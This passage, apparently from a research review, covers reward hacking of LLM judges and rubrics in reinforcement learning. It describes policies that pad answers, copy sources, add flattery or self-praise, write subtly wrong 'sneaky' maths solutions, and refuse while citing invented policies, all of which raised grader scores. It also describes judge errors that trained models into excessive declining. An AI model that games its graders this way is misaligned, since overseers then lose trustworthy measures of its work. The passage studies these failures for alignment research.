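Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, and each question had its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, set the reward in some runs, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, set it in others. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the gold standard.

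To find misread criteria, they gave the panel the same answers and rubrics as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
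| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, then, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was not real. Some of the rise may be due to the judge's inconsistency rather than exploitation, because once a policy stops improving, a larger share of its new credits will come from the judge changing its verdict. But inconsistency wouldn't explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine.

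The figures for the strong judge are less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and so did the panel's unanimous rejections. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the strong judge's runs.

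A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving two items when the rubric asked for three. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without the explanation the rubric required. In 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Better judges may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

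### A higher rubric score for a worse answer

To find criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models judge without it. The panel compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it had started from. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy scored lower than the original.

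| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly listed things to include. Criteria that reward content, disclaimers or style carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or wander. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

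Mahmoud and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it by changing the weights. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and penalties carry 22.5% of the weight in those rubrics. When the panel judged answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, which fits the explanation.

The panel also had instructions in the comparison without a rubric. It had to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the trained policy for writing longer answers with more errors in them. The factual rating also depends on the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long can score lower even if each claim is as reliable as before. When the policy satisfied more of the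 content criteria, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. No patients rated the answers, so it is unknown whether they would rate the trained policy's answers worse.

The trained policy also met fewer of the criteria than the untrained model could already meet when shown the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, it satisfied about 75% of the criteria by weight, as judged by the panel. Without the rubric it satisfied 25%, and training against the weak judge never raised this above 38%.

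### Planting a bias in the judge

A judge's biases are hard to separate in a real training run. Wang and colleagues, who described a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise, therefore added a known bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus if it was there. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model with each feature on two sets of tasks, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

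The delay before exploitation ranged from 68 to 478 steps. In the runs on instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the favoured words at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues connect the delay to how each feature was distributed between good and bad answers early in training. The favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers, so the reward for good work helped to spread them. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. Six runs are too few to establish that features more common in good answers are exploited sooner, but the pattern agrees with the expected-advantage score used by Lyu and colleagues.

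The exploits also damaged the policy's other abilities. Training without the planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This kind of damage does not always lower Arena-Hard scores. The policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks became much worse at following instructions, yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. Arena-Hard's judge may have rewarded the habits it learned.

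This method isolates a judge's bias well, but it can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric. The clean score comes from a judge that uses the same rubric, so if the rubric doesn't mention brevity, the clean score may not fall as answers become bloated. Of the two studies, only the one by Mahmoud and colleagues measures both problems.

### When the rubric asks for something false

Developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics, which can contain their own mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One task was to give a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection. A model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect.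 An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

The judge had applied the rubric as written, so the fault was in the rubric. Depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics, an AI attacker found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8 to 26% of 150 tasks. The rates also depend heavily on the model that decides what counts as dishonest. Qin and colleagues tried three configurations of that model on the same rubrics, answers and scores for 45 difficult tasks, and got rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. They didn't train a policy, so the rates don't show that training would find these answers.

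### Copying instead of writing

Some systems look up passages and then write an answer from them. A natural reward for such a system is the share of its sentences that an automated checker judges to be supported by the passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (October 2026) found that models raised this reward by copying, because the checker judged their own sentences unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones. After training, Qwen3.5-9B had nearly stopped writing sentences of its own.

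Attempts to block the copying led the policy to other shortcuts. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers were shorter and had less substance. A direct penalty on copying made the policy decline to answer most questions. All these standard methods raised the reward, but two LLM judges that compared whole answers did not prefer any of the resulting policies to the untrained model.

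This could happen even if the checker made no mistakes, since a copied sentence is supported by its source. The reward resembled a rubric with a missing criterion, because it measured whether each sentence had support but not whether the answer explained anything or responded to the question.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports training a medical question-answering model with four checkers of this general kind. A checker's usefulness depended on how its verdicts were spread during training, not on its accuracy in separate tests. This fits GRPO, which relies on differences in score within a group.

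### Padding, and a case where the judge did well

A policy trained against an LLM judge does not always hack it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it, and a program could score the explanation exactly. Training the policy on this exact score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871, and training on an LLM judge's score raised the exact score almost as much, to 0.865.

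A simpler automatic check did much worse. It tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra ones never lowered the score. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case listing eight features when three were enough. The check gave it 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Here an LLM judge was the safer grader, perhaps because it could detect when an explanation contained too much. The medical rubrics also led to padding, because they rewarded additions and rarely penalized them.

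### When a judge wrongly rejects answers

Judges can also distort training by rejecting correct answers. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or decline. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with this judge learned to decline 98% of new questions about such capitals. This was not visible in the overall figures for accuracy and declined answers.

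Wrongly accepted answers had a narrower effect, because the policy memorized each one only for the question it belonged to. Correct judgments didn't generalize much either. A policy trained with the full answer key chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained model did by sampling 32 answers and declining when they disagreed. The judge's errors left a lasting habit of declining to answer. This is not an exploit in the sense used here, because the judge has not overrated anything, so a test that looks only for inflated scores would miss it.

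### Which of these habits would a person notice?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues had people rate the trained policies' answers, so sorting the exploits means judging by how the answers look. A human reader would be unlikely to accept some of them, even on a first reading. In one, the policy refuses to write any text, then adds an invented rule and a note praising the refusal. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports another, in which models rewarded by their own verification put stray non-English tokens into stories. In one example, a sentence about a journalist's career breaks off into underscores and symbols. These exploits depend on a grader that treats the policy's comments as evidence or overlooks strings a human reader would notice.

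Human raters might well prefer the padded medical answers too, as the AI judges did. The answers look thorough, stay roughly on topic and include the expected disclaimers, and a rater with a few minutes can't check every claim. People would probably also credit criteria that were only partly met, since the participants studied by Park and colleagues often overlooked missing steps. A careful rater with the rubric at hand might do better, because the rubric lists what to look for.

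A single training run can produce both exploits that a human reader would notice and exploits that might fool one. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trained a model to work through long documents, reports frequent hacking of its LLM judge in early experiments. Its developers then screened answers for special tokens, excessive length, hedging and ambiguity. A reader would spot the special tokens immediately, but might mistake a hedged answer for an honest one.

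Other habits are visible only to someone with the right evidence. A copied passage may seem clear and well sourced to a user, but a rater who compares it with the source can see that the model added nothing. A model that says it doesn't know the capital of a former state looks suitably modest, and the fault shows only when someone asks it about many such capitals or knows that it could have answered.

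## Do people and AI graders make the same mistakes on the same answers?

Most of the biases described so far were found in studies that tested only people or only AI graders. Figures from those studies can't be reliably compared, because the questions, answers and instructions differ. A few studies avoid this problem by giving both kinds of grader the same material.

Two graders share a bias if both favour the same feature, such as length. They may still favour it to different degrees, with one choosing the longer answer 55% of the time and the other 90%. And even if they choose it equally often, they may do so on different questions. Suppose two graders each choose the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs. They could choose it in the same 50 pairs or in opposite ones. If their choices are unrelated,

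expected disagreement = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

where p and q are how often each grader chooses the answer with the feature. With p and q both at 50%, the graders would disagree on half the pairs.

How often a grader favours a feature matters most in training. If a developer hopes to use one grader to catch another's mistakes, it matters more whether the two misgrade the same answers.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

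*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote the results to take it out again. Graders compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both.

The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. To test sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. To test vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw.

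Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. Most of the voters were paid workers who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. The three who judged vagueness had co-written the paper, so they knew what it was testing. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also compared the answers.

The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This figure seems to be for the reward models, since the paper also gives it as their average before retraining. The table shows how often reward models and people chose the answer with more of each feature.

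| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

People and reward models both strongly preferred structured answers, and disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. But two graders who each chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. The low disagreement therefore comes mostly from how often both chose lists, and is weak evidence that they recognized the same cases where a list was a bad idea.

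For jargon, the reward models and people disagreed more than 50% of the time, slightly above the 48% expected if their choices were unrelated. The reward models chose jargon more often than people did, and their choices did not predict when people would accept it.

### LLM judges preferred sycophancy more than people did

The LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if flattery were mainly a weakness of human graders.

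The human figure may be a little low. On 15 of the 100 pairs, the three votes produced a tie or no majority. If the paper counted those pairs as rejections of the sycophantic answer, as its formula implies, people chose that answer in closer to 60% of the pairs where they had a clear preference, which is still well below the rate for LLM judges.

The people were also hired raters reading someone else's question, so the result doesn't show that LLM judges are easier to flatter than users with a stake in the answer. The flattery was mild because the instructions told GPT-4o not to be "over the top", so the result also doesn't show that LLM judges would tolerate gushing praise better than people would.

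The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 50%. This might suggest that people and reward models favor sycophantic answers equally often, but on different questions.

However, the human votes were too inconsistent to support that conclusion. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored each unanimous vote as 100% agreement and each two-to-one vote as 67%. The average for sycophancy was 74.1%, so only about 22% of the pairs with a clear majority were unanimous. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. No grader could reliably match a majority that might have changed with three different voters. The overall rate of about 50% is more trustworthy because it averages over many votes.

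The votes on vagueness were much more consistent, with voters unanimous on about 57% of decided pairs. The reward models still disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs, so the models and the voters probably did judge these answers differently. This is less certain because the voters had designed the test.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared how nine people and two small LLM judges scored 300 answers written by GPT-2, a small and very old language model. The judges' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Inconsistent human scores cannot explain this disagreement, because the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Both judges also gave higher scores than people did, by 23 and 9.5 points out of 100. They gave the same score three times in a row to 97.3%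 and 92.3% of answers, so their errors were mostly not random. More capable judges may do much better on more ordinary answers.

### How slight preferences in the labels become strong ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the preference data used to train their four reward models. When only one answer was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time.

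Under the standard formula for reward models, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.18 points, and a 65.5% preference to about 0.64. If a reward model learned exactly the 0.18-point bonus for jargon, it would always score an answer with jargon above an otherwise equal answer without it, even though only slightly more than half of the labels favored jargon.

In practice the effect is usually weaker, because other differences between answers matter too. But if structured answers in the training data also tend to be more thorough, a reward model may learn to reward the list format when the content is what made those answers better. It can then keep rewarding the format when a policy produces lists with nothing useful in them.

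Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much the graders relied on each feature by calculating the correlation between an answer having more of it and being chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight tendency to choose answers with less of the feature, and +0.36 for the reward model, a moderate tendency to choose answers with more. Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, so the −0.12 doesn't describe the labels used to train the reward models.

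Amplification explains only part of this gap. The training labels favoured lists 65.5% of the time and the reward models chose them 89.5% of the time, but people in the test favoured lists just as much as the models did. The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, less than the 54.4% in the training labels. Human preference for jargon fell more, to 20.9% in the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else separates two answers.

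An AI grader can therefore reproduce its training labels fairly well and still disagree with people. For example, someone may prefer a technical answer because it is more complete rather than because it has more jargon, but the label is the same in either case.

### Studies that begin with disagreements

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead describes a method that looks for features in cases where people and LLM judges disagree. For cases where they agree, it then rewrites the answers to change one feature and records whether the judge's verdict changes.

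According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the researchers began with 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch from five public datasets. Judges changed their verdicts at these average rates:

| Feature | Average share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
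| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o changed 39.4% of its verdicts when answers became comprehensive lists (the match with the earlier 39.4% is a coincidence). In separate tests, it changed 36.6% of its verdicts when the length of an answer changed.

The method is good at finding features that LLM judges weigh differently from people, but it is likely to miss biases they share, because a wrong answer that fools both produces no disagreement. The reversals also measure only how the judge responds to the rewrite. People might change their minds too, and the strong human preference for structure that Bharadwaj and colleagues found suggests that they sometimes would. A judge's switch to the list therefore shows that it is sensitive to lists, but not whether it is more sensitive than a person.

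Whether people and LLM judges make the same mistakes can also depend on the data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that citations influenced both in similar ways in some cases but not in others. Judges sometimes responded to superficial features, such as the year of a cited work, and could penalize inconsistent citations differently from people. Some of these differences may arise because a person can look up a source, while a judge without search tools has to rely on the answer's description of it.

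### Judging debates and one-sided advice

The studies above mostly measure disagreement over preferences, where the human majority isn't necessarily right. Debates about questions with known answers let researchers count each grader's mistakes.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to difficult questions from the QuALITY reading test, without seeing the story each question was about. In a debate, two AI models that had read the story each argued for one of the answers. In the one-sided version, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, so the models could not pass off invented quotations as verified.

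| What the judge received | People's accuracy | LLM judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| One-sided advice | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Human and LLM judges both made more mistakes after one-sided advice than after a debate. But the LLM judges were barely better than chance after one-sided advice, and people's lead over them was 24 points, compared with 12 after a debate.

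The comparison may have put the LLM judges at a disadvantage. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo select the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo was also their strongest judge, so the arguments may have suited its weaknesses better than people's. The researchers also trained 30 human judges and kept only 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices. All the models are now old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

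*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found no such gap in a study of true-or-false claims about COVID-19. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged the claims. GPT-4o then judged the same claims under the same procedures. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%.

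Despite this nearly equal accuracy, people and GPT-4o agreed on only 67.9% of verdicts. Because each claim is either true or false, two wrong verdicts always match, so the two accuracy rates and the agreement rate are enough to estimate how often both were wrong. This happened in about 14% of cases, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were unrelated. When GPT-4o was wrong, people were also wrong about 46% of the time, compared with 30% overall.

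The graders therefore made some of the same mistakes, but each made more than half of its mistakes on claims the other judged correctly. Some claims may have been harder than others, or the debater on the correct side may have argued badly, so the overlap doesn't necessarily come from a shared bias.

With one-sided advice, agreement fell to 52.2%, not significantly different from chance. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of each human judge, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, agreement rose to 64.7%, so some of the disagreement probably came from what people already believed. Those beliefs would have had less effect on whether an LLM judge that wasn't given them accepted or rejected the same advice.

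In debates, the profiles hardly changed agreement with people (66.1%), but GPT-4o's accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%. A judge can apparently make fewer mistakes without agreeing with people more often. This would be a problem for a developer who chooses a judge by its agreement with human raters.

### Judging research proposals

For some tasks, expert opinion is the only available gold standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions about possible research. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

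The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was very confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. A more common measure, available for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

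People would have done much worse on unselected pairs. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among confident judgments made after discussion, agreement was 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. The comparison therefore uses the questions where people were surest, and people had discussed them while the models worked alone.

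Based on the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% to different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but two well-informed people may still disagree about what makes research important.

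Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the researchers' rubric in their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question.

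This seems to have hurt even the best model. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. That is a small sample, but guessing would usually have produced agreement on about half. A policy trained on such a model's verdicts could raise its score by matching each proposal closely to the question's wording, even though the researchers were told not to reward that.

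## Does text optimised for an AI grader also win over people?

People and AI graders make some of the same mistakes when they assess the same ordinary answers. But training against an AI grader favours whatever that grader scores highly, and the resulting answers may be very different from ordinary ones. A developer who trains this way therefore needs to know whether people would also approve of those answers.

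Two experiments from 2024, both using models that are now old, seem to give opposite answers. In one, training against a small AI grader also affected how well people could judge the answers. In the other, an AI grader's scores for a set of essays rose while people's scores eventually fell.

### The prover-verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a game that trains models to give answers others can check. A trusted but weaker model, the verifier, tries to choose the correct answer. A stronger, untrusted model, the prover, tries to persuade the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is right.

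*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to grade-school maths problems with known answers. The policy, called the prover, wrote worked solutions, and the AI grader, called the verifier, scored them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

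Each round of training began with a fresh verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones written by earlier provers. The researchers then trained the prover in two roles. In both, it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored above average for that problem, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from these sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next.

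The goal is a prover and verifier with two properties. Completeness means the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, so its false-positive rate would be zero even for tricks nobody has thought to test. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold in an idealised version of the game when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, but real language models achieve them only approximately.

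### How well people could check the solutions

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each and could not use calculators or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements, and half of the solutions were correct.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an initial experiment that trained a prover for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

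The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check over successive rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they judged the starting model's solutions, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model. The paper plots people's accuracy but doesn't give the figures. The axis on its main graph runs from 65% to 85%, so the differences there are at most about 20 percentage points.

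This result shows that clarity can transfer from an AI grader to people, but not that exploits can. The helpful prover wasn't rewarded for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, so the sneaky prover is the more relevant test of whether exploits transfer.

Early sneaky solutions could be absurd. One responded to a problem about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it. A later one correctly added up the areas of three rooms to be painted, but then divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest followed logically, but the mistake raised each person's share of the cost from $75 to $100.

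People judged sneaky solutions fairly accurately at first, and less accurately in later rounds. But this finding comes from a pilot study with only 10 people, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, and their main study did not include sneaky solutions.

The pilot also tested a setup closer to ordinary training against an AI grader, in which the verifier's score was the prover's only reward. In each round, training continued until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. People's accuracy did not differ significantly across the three rounds tested. Because the pilot didn't compare these rounds with the starting model, this result can't show whether the exploits misled people at all.

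### Essays revised to please a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used a language model to revise 23 human-written college application essays without changing the model's weights. One copy of the model graded each essay and suggested improvements, a second copy revised it, and the process repeated five times.

The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities used the same rubric. Each version of an essay had three human graders, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

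With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge and human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the revised essays much higher. By the last revision, the human scores had fallen while the judge's had not. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising from both. On the other criteria, the human graders either saw no further improvement after the first revision or thought the essays got worse towards the end.

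Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or advice, and those scores stayed close to people's. The same model therefore didn't favour the revised essays when it read them afresh, which is evidence against the idea that it rewards a kind of writing people dislike.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge relied on the same misleading shortcuts because they were the same model. This can't fully explain the result, since the judge that read the essays afresh was also the same model. The number of previous rounds the author and judge could each see, either one or three, also seems to have mattered. The gap between the judge's scores and people's was clear when both saw the same number, and larger when both saw three, but it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers.

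A bias towards treating each draft as better than the last doesn't explain the results well either. It might inflate scores whenever the judge was shown earlier drafts, but the judge was shown some history in all four settings. However, each setting had only 23 series of revisions, so a gap could have remained without reaching statistical significance.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. It still gave higher scores than people did, but people's scores rose in the later revisions.

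### Why the results might differ

| | Maths solutions | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| How the text changed | Reinforcement learning | Repeated revision |
| Check on true quality during optimisation | Known answers | None |
| AI grader | Much smaller than the policy, retrained each round | Same model as the author, not retrained |
| Extra material the AI grader saw | None | Earlier drafts and advice |
| Time people had | 45 seconds, or 1 minute in the pilot | No limit reported |

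These differences occurred together, so the experiments can't show which of them mattered. The method used to change the text may matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts. In a worked example, the behaviour each method favours depends on where the grader's flaw lies. Revision and training might therefore lead to different exploits even with the same grader.

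Using similar models as policy and grader also caused trouble in the maths experiment, where a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. There is little reason to expect tricks tailored to one model's peculiarities to work on people.

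### Does the exploit still look like a competent answer?

An exploit is more likely to transfer to people if the AI grader already rejects obvious nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable and produced solutions that no attentive person would accept. One solution to a question about a father's age contained repeated promises to introduce useful notation and ended with the conclusion that he had paid 385 dollars.

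The larger verifier in the main experiment learned from earlier tricks, which led the sneaky prover to produce more careful solutions. GPT-4 rated small portions of the prover's incorrect solutions. Over the rounds, the average portion became more valid, while the worst remained clearly wrong. A hurried reader could easily miss a single mistake in an otherwise sensible solution.

Fixing an AI grader's obvious weaknesses may therefore leave exploits that are more likely to fool people. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions declined, which fits this idea, but the pilot is too weak to establish it. An exploit can also fool several AI graders without looking competent. For example, a refusal citing an invented policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

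### Do both graders see the same evidence?

In the maths experiment, the verifier and the people both saw the problem and the solution. In the essay experiment, the judge also saw earlier drafts. Its scores agreed with people's once it could no longer see those drafts.

An AI grader may also have less context than people do. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes training a chatbot to talk more like a person, using a reward model that scored replies without access to the conversation. The reward model performed reasonably well in separate tests, but the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding replies that were not logically consistent. Someone taking part in the conversation would be better able to notice this.

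The same false claim may fool both graders if neither can use the relevant evidence. This may have happened in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where neither the reward model nor the hurried raters could check invented evidence against the full story. Giving the story only to the reward model might have prevented some of these errors. More time might have helped the raters catch what the reward model missed.

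### How long do people have?

Kirchner and colleagues tested people only under a time limit, so their study can't show which errors people would have caught with more time.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that image-recognition networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They optimised each alteration against ten networks at once and blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. The altered images also fooled two networks that were not used to make them, in 57 to 89% of cases depending on the images and the test.

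They then showed images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes with the altered images than with the originals. To check that the alterations weren't just making the pictures harder to see, they also tested the added pattern upside down. The flipped pattern had almost no effect on the networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the upright one.

In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to the networks and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Their choices matched the alteration more often than chance would predict, so the alterations pushed people and networks in the same direction.

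With unlimited time, people generally recognized the images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest this may be because connections in the brain that feed information back to earlier stages of vision make people more resistant to such images, or because people are vulnerable to other alterations that these networks can't reveal.

A smaller effect can persist when people have no time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat. With the weakest alterations, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. People and machines can therefore share a bias that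 is far too weak in people to make them misidentify the picture.

Other studies disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate how a network will label an altered or artificial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and fell almost to chance under tighter controls. People can also anticipate a mistake without making it themselves. For example, someone might correctly predict that an LLM judge will accept "{" but not be fooled by it.

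The analogy with text has other limits. Elsayed and colleagues used the networks' internal workings to calculate each alteration, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning usually learns only from scores. Their viewers also couldn't look again. Someone with 45 seconds can reread a step and check a sum, so a misleading solution has to withstand at least some reasoning. The image studies make it plausible that time pressure exposes weaknesses people share with machines, but we can't use them to predict how often this happens with written answers.

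Elsayed and colleagues suspected that using many networks helped the alterations affect people. In an informal demonstration with one cat picture, using fewer networks made the altered image look less like a dog. If the same applies to text, training against several different judges could remove exploits that work on only one judge while leaving those most likely to fool people.

### Later work on the text experiments

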